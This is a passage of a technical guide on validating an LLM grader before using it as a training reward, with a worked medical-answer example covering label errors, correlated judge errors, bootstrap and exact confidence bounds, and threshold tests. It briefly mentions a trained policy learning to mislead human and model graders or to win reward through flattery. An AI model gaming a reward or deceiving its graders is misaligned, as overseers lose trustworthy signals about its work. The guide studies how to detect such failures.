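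Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*. They labelled 540 machine-written texts for faithfulness to their source data and revised a judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores fitted the labels better. When they tested the final prompt on 108 held-out texts, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while that of Kimi K3, which they had not used for tuning, hardly changed (0.712 to 0.711). Chance may account for some of DeepSeek's drop, since 108 texts is a small sample and exact agreement fell less sharply, from 54.8% to 48.1%. *ShiJianBench* refined its judge's prompt against 300 adjudicated episodes and then reported agreement of 0.89 and 0.70 on the same 300, so these figures don't show how much of that agreement would carry over to new episodes.

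The split should be by prompt. If one answer to a question is in the tuning set and another is in the held-out set, a grader adjusted to the first has an advantage on the second. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* assigns whole questions to its training, development and test sets, so all four responses to a question stay together. The medical team should treat rewordings of the same question as one prompt.

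In the worked example, the 800 labels are the held-out set, and the team needs a separate set for tuning, perhaps 50 outputs per stratum from other prompts. Someone who does not work on the grader should keep the 800 labels until the grader's prompt, model version and settings are final. If the team changes the grader in response to the results, those labels become tuning data and the next test needs fresh ones. Even with fresh labels, repeated attempts increase the risk of a false pass. An inadequate grader with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

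### What label errors do to the results

For pass/fail verdicts, agreement depends on how often each side is wrong and how often both are wrong together:

agreement = 1 − grader's error rate − people's error rate + 2 × share of outputs both get wrong

If the grader and the human labelers are each right 95% of the time and err independently, both are right on 90.25% of outputs and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Even a perfect grader would agree with the human labels only 95% of the time, which is one reason to set thresholds relative to human agreement.

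Adjudication helps if raters err independently. With two raters who are each right 95% of the time and an equally accurate adjudicator, the final label is right 99.3% of the time. The grader then agrees with that label 94.3% of the time, which is close to the grader's true accuracy.

Shared errors raise agreement instead. If the grader shares half of people's errors, agreement in the example rises to 95%. If it shares all of them, agreement is 100%, although the grader is still wrong on one output in twenty. Agreement overstates the grader's accuracy whenever the grader shares more than half of people's errors. This could easily happen with medical answers, since a hurried reader and a language model may both accept a fluent paragraph with a wrong dose. Training can also make a policy better at misleading people.

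Small label errors can greatly change the false-positive rate. In stratum A, people failed only 16 answers, and the grader passed 6 of them, a rate of 37.5%. If people had wrongly failed 2% of the good answers, or about four, the grader would probably have passed those four. Four of its six apparent false positives would then be labelling mistakes, and its true rate would be 2 in 12, or 17%. In stratum B, if 10 of the 124 answers that both people and the grader passed were actually bad, the false-positive rate would be 24 in 80, or 30%, instead of 20%. To catch both kinds of error, a specialist could recheck every answer that people failed and a random sample of those they passed, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

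### Two recent validations

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, validated a grader for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. Three authors labelled 299 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, discussed their disagreements and then finalized their own labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 responses, or 92.0%, with a kappa of 0.840.

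The grader flagged all 131 responses that people considered sycophantic, but also 24 of the 168 that they considered acceptable. Its false-positive rate (sycophantic responses passed) was therefore 0%, and its false-negative rate (acceptable responses flagged) was 14.3%. The upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval on the false-positive rate is 2.3%. A policy trained against this grader would at first have little chance of being rewarded for flattery, but it might learn to withhold reassurance that users deserve.

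The grader erred more often on ambiguous responses. It disagreed with the majority on 6 of the 28 responses that split the annotators two to one (21%), compared with 18 of the 269 on which they were unanimous (7%). Still, three quarters of the disagreements were on unanimous responses, so ambiguity explains only some of them. The grader may also be stricter than the annotators. It flagged 52% of responses, while individual annotators flagged between 37% and 46%, even after their discussion. As the paper points out, the annotators' agreement with one another (93.7%) does not estimate independent human agreement, because they had discussed the cases.

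Bhattacharjee and colleagues had expert labels for 126 further examples. They put 27 in the grader's prompt and held out the other 99 for testing. The grader matched the adjudicated verdict on 92.9% of those 99.

The grader and the two annotators had an easier task in the hallucination study by Chauhan and colleagues, which used 400 answers balanced by the grader's verdict, because they could compare each short answer with a reference answer. The table gives agreement on the 80 answers from each dataset.

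| Dataset | Between annotators | Grader and annotator 1 | Grader and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (mathematics) | 98.8% | 100% | 98.8% |
| BigMath (mathematics) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 92.5% | 98.8% | 91.2% |

The annotators agreed with each other on 97.5% of answers overall. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the grader adds no more noise than people do, and attribute the lower figures on HotpotQA to ambiguous reference answers. That is plausible, but annotator 2 may have made more mistakes there. They compare the grader with each annotator separately and not with an adjudicated label, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. On SimpleQA the annotators agreed on all 80 answers, and the grader differed from both on two, which look like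 real grader errors.

### Questions with more than one defensible verdict

Raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen for a sprained ankle and advises people with kidney disease to ask a pharmacist first, but doesn't mention stomach ulcers. If the criteria require "the main warnings", a careful doctor could defend a pass or a fail. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may consider both verdicts reasonable.

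Most labelling tasks make raters choose one verdict, which permanently loses information. Suppose 60% of raters pass an answer. This could mean that 60% think it must pass and 40% think it must fail, or that 20% think it must pass and 80% consider either verdict reasonable and choose at random. The labels would look the same, although in the second case nobody thinks the answer must fail. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable, which they call a response set.

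The way raters choose when either verdict is reasonable can change which grader looks best. Across 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In one task, detecting toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by agreement with forced choices, while Mistral Small, which did best against response sets, ranked seventh. The researchers had no response sets from people, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions, and the size of the loss depends on those assumptions. The evidence that models differ is more direct, because the researchers could ask each model for both kinds of rating.

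Their simplest remedy is a "maybe" option with a clear instruction to choose it when both verdicts are reasonable. This should be separate from "cannot tell", which means the rater lacks the knowledge or information to decide. For existing data with only forced choices, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full response sets.

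The medical team must still turn a "maybe" into a reference label. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who will use the judge should decide how. For training, the team could count a "maybe" as a fail, since rewarding a doubtful answer is probably worse than withholding a reward. The team should write this rule into the criteria before labelling and give the grader the same rule.

A majority vote discards similar information, because it records a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict as the same label and ignores the reason for the dissent. If two general doctors pass an answer and a pharmacist fails it because of a drug interaction, the majority label is wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, three annotators label every item, rather than a third labeling only the disputed ones, so that the researchers can distinguish a consistent difference between raters from occasional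 slips. The team should keep every rater's verdict and reason, and let the adjudicator overrule the majority.

### Panels of models in place of people

A panel of strong language models could label all 20,000 outputs for much less than people would charge for 800. The objection is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

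effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine models gave the same verdict, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

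Panels of people had about twice as many effective votes as the models, between 4.0 and 5.8, although this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the model verdicts counted as errors may be defensible. But the models had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the best ones of late 2026. Better models should make fewer errors, but those errors may be just as correlated. The same panel of models had 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where it was right 92.7% of the time.

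Correlated errors are especially harmful when the grader is a language model. The highest correlation Kohli found between two models was 0.60. If a grader and a panel were each wrong on 5% of outputs and their errors had that correlation, they would agree 96.2% of the time, which is higher than the grader's true accuracy of 95%. About three fifths of the grader's errors would not show up as disagreements, because the panel would make them too. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that models agreed with one another more than with people on two datasets.

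The strongest model does not always produce the best labels. On a set of difficult cases in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, GPT-5.4 agreed with blinded human raters 77% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini agreed 87% of the time. Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-4o for its reference labels, and a human audit of 100 responses found 90.9% weighted agreement with them. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, which many graders for open-ended answers have to judge.

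A panel is therefore a poor source of reference labels for the gate, but it can help people find errors. The team could run one over the 19,200 unlabelled outputs and have people read the outputs where it disagrees with the grader. As with a second grader, people should also read a random sample of the outputs where every model agrees with the grader.

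## Computing the confidence bound by bootstrap

The bootstrap resamples the labelled outputs to estimate how much an observed agreement rate would vary from one sample to another. The same procedure works for error rates, Youden's J and Cohen's kappa, so one program can produce every bound the team needs.

### The procedure

1. In each stratum, draw 200 outputs at random from the 200 labelled ones, with replacement. Each output keeps its human label and its grader verdict.
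2. Recompute the measure from the outputs drawn. An output drawn twice counts twice.
3. For pooled agreement, average the strata by weight. For a pooled error rate, weight the counts first and then divide.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 values. For agreement, J or kappa, the 5th percentile is the lower bound. For an error rate, the 95th percentile is the upper bound.

Each resample leaves out about 37% of the outputs and repeats others. In stratum D, where the grader agrees with people on 156 outputs, one resample might contain 149 agreements and the next 161. The team draws within each stratum because it fixed the number of labels per stratum in advance. If it drew from all 800 outputs together, the number from D would change from one resample to the next.

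Applied to the four counts for each stratum, the procedure gives these bounds:

| Stratum | Agreement, lower | False-positive rate, upper | False-negative rate, upper | Youden's J, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.5% | 58% | 4% | 0.39 |
| B | 86.5% | 28% | 8% | 0.67 |
| C | 88.5% | 11% | 17% | 0.75 |
| D | 73.0% | 62% | 4% | 0.36 |
| Pooled | 90.4% | 25% | 5% | 0.72 |

The bound for A's false-positive rate is 20 points above the observed 37.5%, because people failed only 16 answers there.

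The normal approximation provides a quick check on the agreement bounds:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For D this is 0.78 − 1.645 × 0.0293, or 73.2%. The other strata come to 92.5%, 86.5% and 88.8%, and the pooled figure to 90.5%. These differ slightly from the bootstrap percentiles because agreement among 200 outputs can only change in steps of half a percentage point. In C, the 5th percentile lies almost exactly between two steps, so about four bootstrap runs in ten would give 89.0% instead of 88.5%. The rest of the example therefore uses the figures from the formula, which don't have these steps.

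Using 10,000 repetitions is also worthwhile because it reduces the random variation from resampling. The computed 5th percentile then usually falls between the true 4.6th and 5.4th percentiles, compared with about the 3.6th and 6.4th for 1,000 repetitions. The team should fix the random seed beforehand so that nobody can rerun the program until a bound improves.

Most software reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, which runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. Its lower end is stricter than the one-sided bound used here. For D, it would be about 72.3% instead of 73.2%. The team can get a one-sided 95% bound by requesting a two-sided 90% interval and using its lower end. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that fall outside treatment guidelines, gives a two-sided interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for experts' agreement with its judge. The corresponding one-sided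 bound would be a little above 85.6%.

All these bounds treat the labelled outputs as a sample of everything the policy could write under the same conditions. If the team cared only about the 1,000 outputs it collected for D, the bound would rise to about 73.7%, because a fifth of them are already labelled. The lower figure is the right one because training will produce new outputs.

### Measures without a simple formula

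For agreement within one stratum, the normal formula takes one line and the bootstrap adds little. A bound for J is harder to compute because J combines two rates with different denominators, and the number of bad answers changes from sample to sample. Kappa is also harder because it depends on how often people and the grader each pass an answer. Approximate formulas exist for both, but each variant requires a new derivation. The bootstrap needs only the code that computes the measure. In D, kappa is 0.50 and its bootstrap lower bound is about 0.40.

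Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout for this reason, resampling whatever unit the evaluation sampled. The judge with a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers (two-sided interval 0.03 to 0.34) had a J of 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's (0.42 to 0.64). The interval for the difference ran from 0.19 to 0.51, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A second judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, so the data could not rule out that the judge's verdicts carried no information about which answers were right.

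The bootstrap also works well for weighted rates. In the earlier sample of 100 passes and 100 fails, the weighted false-positive rate was 29.6%. To bound it, the team resamples the passes and the fails separately and applies the weights of 0.80 and 0.20 each time, which gives an upper bound of about 39%. Ignoring the weights and putting 10 out of 105 into the normal formula would give an upper bound of 14%.

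Resamples that contain no bad answers need a rule in advance, because their false-positive rate is undefined. If a stratum has only three bad answers among 200, this happens in about one resample in twenty. The cautious choice is to count the false-positive rate in those resamples as 100%.

### Percentile, BCa and studentised bounds

The percentile method reads the bound straight from the sorted values. It is easy to explain but slightly too generous for high agreement rates. A rate of 95% has more room to fall than to rise, so its sampling distribution is skewed. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) calculates that the percentile method makes only about a third of the correction that skewness requires. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, DiCiccio and Efron (1996) survey two refinements that correct for more of the skewness.

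The first is BCa, short for bias-corrected and accelerated. It still reads the bound from the sorted resamples, but at a different percentile. Adapted to a one-sided 95% bound, the formula that Efron and Narasimhan (2021) give in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs* is

percentile to use = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.645) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.645)))

Here Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a probability. The bias term z₀ is zero if half of the resampled values fall below the observed value. The acceleration a reflects how quickly the standard error changes with the true rate. In stratum A both are about −0.05, so the formula gives 0.029. The team therefore uses the 2.9th percentile instead of the 5th, and the bound falls from 92.5% to 92.0%.

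The z₀ calculation needs an adjustment for agreement rates because many resamples tie with the observed value. In A, about 13% of resamples contain exactly 190 agreements, the observed number. The usual calculation counts only resamples below the observed value, which would give z₀ = −0.21 and lower the bound to about 91.5%. The 92.0% bound follows the rule used by the statistics program MedCalc, which counts half of the ties as below.

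The second refinement, the studentised or bootstrap-t method, divides each resample's departure from the observed value by that resample's own standard error:

t* = (resampled rate − observed rate) / standard error in the resample

The lower bound is the observed rate minus the 95th percentile of t* times the observed standard error. In A that percentile is 2.26, well above the 1.645 used in the normal formula, and the bound is 91.5%. In Hesterberg's simulations with strongly skewed data, this method needed about 100 observations to come within 10% of the intended miss rate on each side, while the percentile method needed about 2,400.

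The studentised method requires a standard error for every resample. For kappa, this may mean running a second bootstrap inside the first, and 100 inner resamples for each of 10,000 outer ones would add a million calculations. Hesterberg also notes that the method performs poorly for correlation coefficients unless they are transformed first. BCa is therefore more practical for most measures in the example. Some software also offers a "basic" or reverse percentile interval, which is the mirror image of the percentile interval. It is asymmetric in the wrong direction when data are skewed, and Hesterberg advises against using it.

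### Where the bootstrap fails

Suppose a stratum has 30 labels and the grader agrees with people on all of them. Every resample also contains 30 agreements, so all 10,000 agreement rates are 100%, and so is the bootstrap lower bound. Yet a grader with a true agreement rate of 90.5% would still agree on all 30 about one time in twenty. The exact binomial lower bound is 90.5%, the solution of p³⁰ = 0.05.

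The same thing happens to an error rate when the sample contains no errors, because every resample then contains none either. The sycophancy grader passed none of 131 sycophantic responses, so the bootstrap upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0%, compared with an exact bound of 2.3%.

A bootstrap interval from a small sample tends to be too narrow, even when the sample contains some errors. Hesterberg calculates that a percentile interval designed to miss 2.5% of the time on each side misses about 3.6% of the time with 20 observations and 7.7% with five, even when the data are normally distributed. He calls it backward to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) resampled 15 essay answers from a Thai law examination 5,000 times. Agreement among the model judges exceeded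 agreement among the human examiners by 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.76. That interval is wide, but with only 15 answers it is probably still too narrow.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report the most direct test of confidence intervals for language-model evaluation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula in large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this simulation of 80,000 datasets with five random seeds. For each dataset, they computed intervals by several methods and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy.

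With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples also contained it less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap had the same problem with the F1 score, which, like J, is computed from counts of true and false positives and negatives. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some normal intervals extended beyond 0% or 100%, and others had zero width.

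These tests used two-sided intervals, averaged results over all accuracies, and used at most 100 questions. A gate uses only one side, usually at high rates, where a two-sided test can be misleading because an interval that misses too often on one side and too rarely on the other can still have the right overall coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that skewness matters more for one-sided bounds. They also show that the normal formula's coverage is erratic. With 100 observations, the coverage of its two-sided 95% interval is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%, because the observed count can only be a whole number.

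A direct calculation shows that the problem remains with the example's 200 labels. If a grader's true agreement rate in a stratum were 94%, the normal formula would put the lower bound above 94% in 8.3% of samples instead of 5%. This error is dangerous because it would make the grader look better than it is.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian bounds

For a single rate, three other methods are as easy to run as the bootstrap and more reliable in small samples.

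The exact bound, also called Clopper–Pearson, is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. The Wilson bound uses a normal approximation too, but it takes the standard error from the possible true rate being tested instead of the observed rate. With z = 1.645, its formula is

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simplest Bayesian bound starts with every true rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After x agreements in n outputs, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the bound is its 5th percentile. For 30 agreements in 30, the Wilson bound is 91.7%, the Bayesian bound is 90.8% and the exact bound is 90.5%.

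The table gives the lower bounds on agreement in the worked example.

| Stratum | Observed | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| B | 90% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| C | 92% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| D | 78% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider exact intervals too wide. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson for samples of 40 or fewer, or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior. The exact method's advantage is that its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true rate. In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) measures how much this guarantee widens the intervals and increases the required sample size.

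The exact method is a sensible choice for a gate when the figure is agreement or one of the two error rates within a stratum. Its bounds in the table differ from the Wilson bounds by at most 0.2 points, and a bound that errs on the low side only makes the team more careful. In stratum A, the exact method raises the upper bound on the false-positive rate from 58% to 61%. The team can keep the bootstrap for J, kappa and pooled figures, but it should write down which method counts before it sees the labels.

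Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, tested lower and upper bounds separately on samples of 30. The normal and Wilson formulas erred in opposite directions, and Wilson's lower bounds were somewhat cautious at high rates. They also suggest capping the lower bound at the value a perfect sample of the same size would support. The cap is 90.5% for 30 labels, which would replace Wilson's 91.7%, and 98.5% for 200 labels.

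To apply the Bayesian method to J, the team adds one to each of a stratum's four counts and draws 10,000 sets of four shares from a Dirichlet distribution, the Beta distribution's counterpart for more than two categories. The team computes J for each set and takes the 5th percentile. For A, this gives a bound of about 0.40, close to the bootstrap's 0.39. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the same approach had nearly the right coverage for F1 where the bootstrap's coverage was too low. But the starting assumption affects the estimated rates of rare errors. D has only two false negatives, and adding one to each count raises its estimated false-negative rate from 1.7% to 2.5%.

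No exact method covers the pooled agreement rate, because its strata have different rates and weights. A common approach is to convert the estimate into an effective sample size, the number of labels from a simple random sample that would give the same standard error:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

For pooled agreement this is 0.922 × 0.078 / 0.0105², or about 650, so the 800 labels give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 650. Wilson's formula with 650 labels gives a lower bound of 90.3%. Liu and Kott warn that pooled bounds can be unreliable when some strata are sampled much more heavily than others. In one of their simulations, with strata of 10, 10 and 30 labels, coverage fell as low as 74% for one method and 88% for the adapted exact method. The example's strata have many more labels, but the sampling is still uneven, since the team labels one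 output in 50 in A and one in five in D. This is another reason to rely more on the stratum bounds than on the pooled one.

### Several rollouts from one prompt

The calculations so far rely on each stratum's 200 outputs coming from 200 different prompts. If the team instead labels eight rollouts for each of 25 prompts, the first step of the procedure has to change.

The team draws 25 prompts with replacement, rather than 200 individual outputs, and includes all eight rollouts each time it draws a prompt. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a version of this for one of its judges, resampling 135 whole submissions to compute a confidence interval for the judge's kappa with five experts.

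The effective sample size follows the formula already used for panels of judges, with k rollouts per prompt in place of the judges and ρ as the correlation between errors on the same prompt:

labels / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Xin estimated ρ at 0.53 for a mathematics answer checker, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.56 from resampling whole groups. With eight rollouts per prompt, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so 200 labels give about as much precision as 42 labels on separate prompts. Stratum B's lower bound falls from 86.5% to about 82% by the normal formula, and to about 80% by Wilson's. To match the precision of 200 labels on separate prompts, the team would need about 940 labels at eight per prompt.

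Differences in prompt difficulty may explain some of this correlation, but they don't change the calculation, because the bound has to allow for the chance that the team drew unusually easy prompts, whatever makes them easy.

The more serious problem is that the correlation of 0.53 may not apply to another grader. Xin compared rule-based verdicts with an answer key, not with human labels, and the correlation varied from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. The 200 labels would be worth 118 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but only 34 at 0.69. The team can estimate its own correlation, but 25 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate. One of Xin's estimates rose from zero with 29 groups of rollouts to 0.66 with 243.

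The bootstrap is also too optimistic when there are few prompts, because its accuracy depends on the number of prompts. With 25 prompts, Hesterberg's adjustment for small samples means taking the 4th percentile instead of the 5th. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage in small samples. The normal formula did not, with or without its usual correction for clusters. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made alternative outside Bayesian statistics, but a package manual on CRAN, the public archive for the R programming language, describes a score interval for a proportion from clustered data, in the same family as Wilson's interval.

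### Variation between raters and between grader calls

The bootstrap keeps every human label fixed, so its bounds describe agreement with the labels these raters produced. Another panel might have decided some cases differently. Suppose replacing the panel would typically move the agreement rate in B by two points. Combining this with the standard error of 2.1 points from sampling outputs gives √(2.1² + 2²), or 2.9 points, and the lower bound falls from 86.5% to 85.2%.

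Those two points are hard to estimate. In principle, the team could resample raters as well as outputs, but with three raters this would underestimate the variation, because the ordinary bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three raters and 0.71 for two. Computing the grader's agreement with each rater separately is more informative. He and colleagues do this as one of their comparisons, treating the judge as an additional rater and averaging its agreement with each person. Resampling outputs would not reveal, for example, that the grader agrees with one doctor on 93% of answers and with another on 86%.

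Another method is to draw one rater's original label at random each time an output enters a resample. The bound then reflects disagreement among raters, but it applies to agreement with a single rater rather than with the adjudicated label. Agreement with a single rater is usually lower, so the team should not compare this bound with a threshold set for adjudicated labels.

A prompted grader that samples its verdict may pass an answer on one call and fail the same answer on the next. If training will call the grader once per rollout, the team should call it once per labelled output. The ordinary bootstrap then includes this randomness, because each of the 200 verdicts is one draw from the grader's possible verdicts.

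Calling the grader several times on each output makes the estimate slightly more precise. Suppose that in B the grader is always right on 170 outputs, always wrong on 10 and equally likely to pass or fail the other 20. Its expected agreement is 90%. With one call per output, the lower bound is typically 86.5%. With five calls per output and agreement averaged over them, it rises to about 86.9%. To compute that bound, the team draws outputs, then draws five calls with replacement from those made for each one. Fiedler's intervals also include variation between runs where a judge was run more than once.

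Averaging agreement over five calls is different from taking the grader's majority verdict. If a grader is right on 80% of calls for every output, and its calls are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. A team that validates the majority verdict but trains on single calls would test a better grader than the one that supplies the reward.

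## Setting thresholds and deciding whether training may start

The team needs a threshold to compare the bound with before it can decide whether training may start. The threshold can be a fixed figure, such as 85% agreement, or depend on how well people agree with one another on the same outputs.

### Fixed thresholds

In the worked example, every stratum must meet two illustrative conditions before training may start. The lower bound on agreement must be at least 85%, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate must be at most 30%. Neither number comes from theory. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no universal standard exists for how high accuracy or a similar measure should be, since the right level may vary between datasets.

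The team can choose a limit on false positives by working out what share of the rewards would go to bad answers. If the grader passed 30% of bad answers and its false-negative rates stayed as observed, that share would be about 3% in stratum A, 14% in B and 44% in C. The shares differ because people fail 8% of the answers in A, 35% in B and 70% in C. To keep the share to at most a fifth in every stratum, the team would need a limit of about 10% in C.

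Fixed thresholds also don't account for how hard the labelling is. Suppose any two doctors agree on 80% of answers. A grader that judged as well as a third doctor would agree with each of them about 80% of the time, so it would fail a threshold of 85% agreement with a single doctor.

### Thresholds relative to people

The usual way to compare a grader with a person is a non-inferiority test, which checks that the grader is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose another doctor labels the 200 answers in stratum B and matches the reference label on 184 of them (92%), while the grader matches it on 180 (90%). On 12 answers only the doctor matches the reference, and on 8 only the grader does. The difference is −2 points with a standard error of 2.2, so its lower bound is −5.7 points. With a margin of 5 points the grader would fail, although it may well be almost as good as the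 doctor, and the team would need more labels to find out.

Automated essay scoring provides a precedent. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service combined fixed and relative criteria:

- Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- That kappa is no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human scorers.
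- The average machine score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.
- Within each subgroup of test-takers, the averages are within 0.10 standard deviations.

The subgroup check matters because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can cancel in the overall average. In the worked example, the grader's overall pass rate is 0.07 standard deviations above the human pass rate, which is acceptable. In stratum D, the grader passes 80% of answers while people pass 60%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations, so D fails the check. But stratum A has a gap of only 0.04 because its six false positives nearly cancel its four false negatives, so a check on averages cannot replace a limit on the false-positive rate.

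### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test, or alt-test, is for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with each person in turn:

1. At least three people label the same outputs. Between 50 and 100 outputs are usually enough.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each output, it calculates what share of the other people agree with the grader and what share agree with the person set aside.
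3. It counts how often the grader does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. It subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's score and uses a paired t-test to check whether the grader's score is significantly higher than what remains.
5. It repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests.
6. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

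The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose the grader and one doctor tie on 84 answers out of 100, the grader does better on 6 and the doctor does better on 10. The grader scores 90% and the doctor 94%. With an allowance of 0.2, the t-statistic is −4.0 and the grader wins easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it is −1.5, which is not significant (p = 0.07). In Calderon and colleagues' experiments on ten datasets, nearly every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A team could therefore make almost any grader pass or fail by choosing the allowance after seeing the labels.

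Skewed labels are a more serious problem for training. In one set of summary ratings, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top score would pass their test. The same would happen in stratum A, where a program that passed every answer would do worse than a given doctor on only about 8% of answers, well within an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to outputs with rare labels, and a team using the test on a stratum like A should do so.

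Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and using a smaller allowance when agreement is low. For a grader used in several domains, they recommend testing each domain separately and applying one correction across all the comparisons.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same people to label every output, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that needs only several human labels per output, whoever gave them. It uses a bootstrap:

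1. Draw outputs at random with replacement.
2. For each one, draw three of its human labels.
3. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels with the grader's verdict.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for any number of raters.
5. Subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's and add a margin.
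6. Repeat many times. The grader passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

For panels of three, the default margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the human panel's alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.67. If people agree less and their alpha is 0.40, the margin doubles to 0.06.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers. With 200 outputs, it approved 98% of simulated graders that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 outputs, it approved 88% of the more accurate ones. Pass/fail labels need more outputs than labels with several categories. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on real image labels with known answers. It approved 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least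 as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Unlike the unweighted alt-test, this test would catch a program that passes everything in stratum A. If three doctors agreed on every answer there, replacing one of them with that program would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

The test is unreliable when people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that the grader shares with people.

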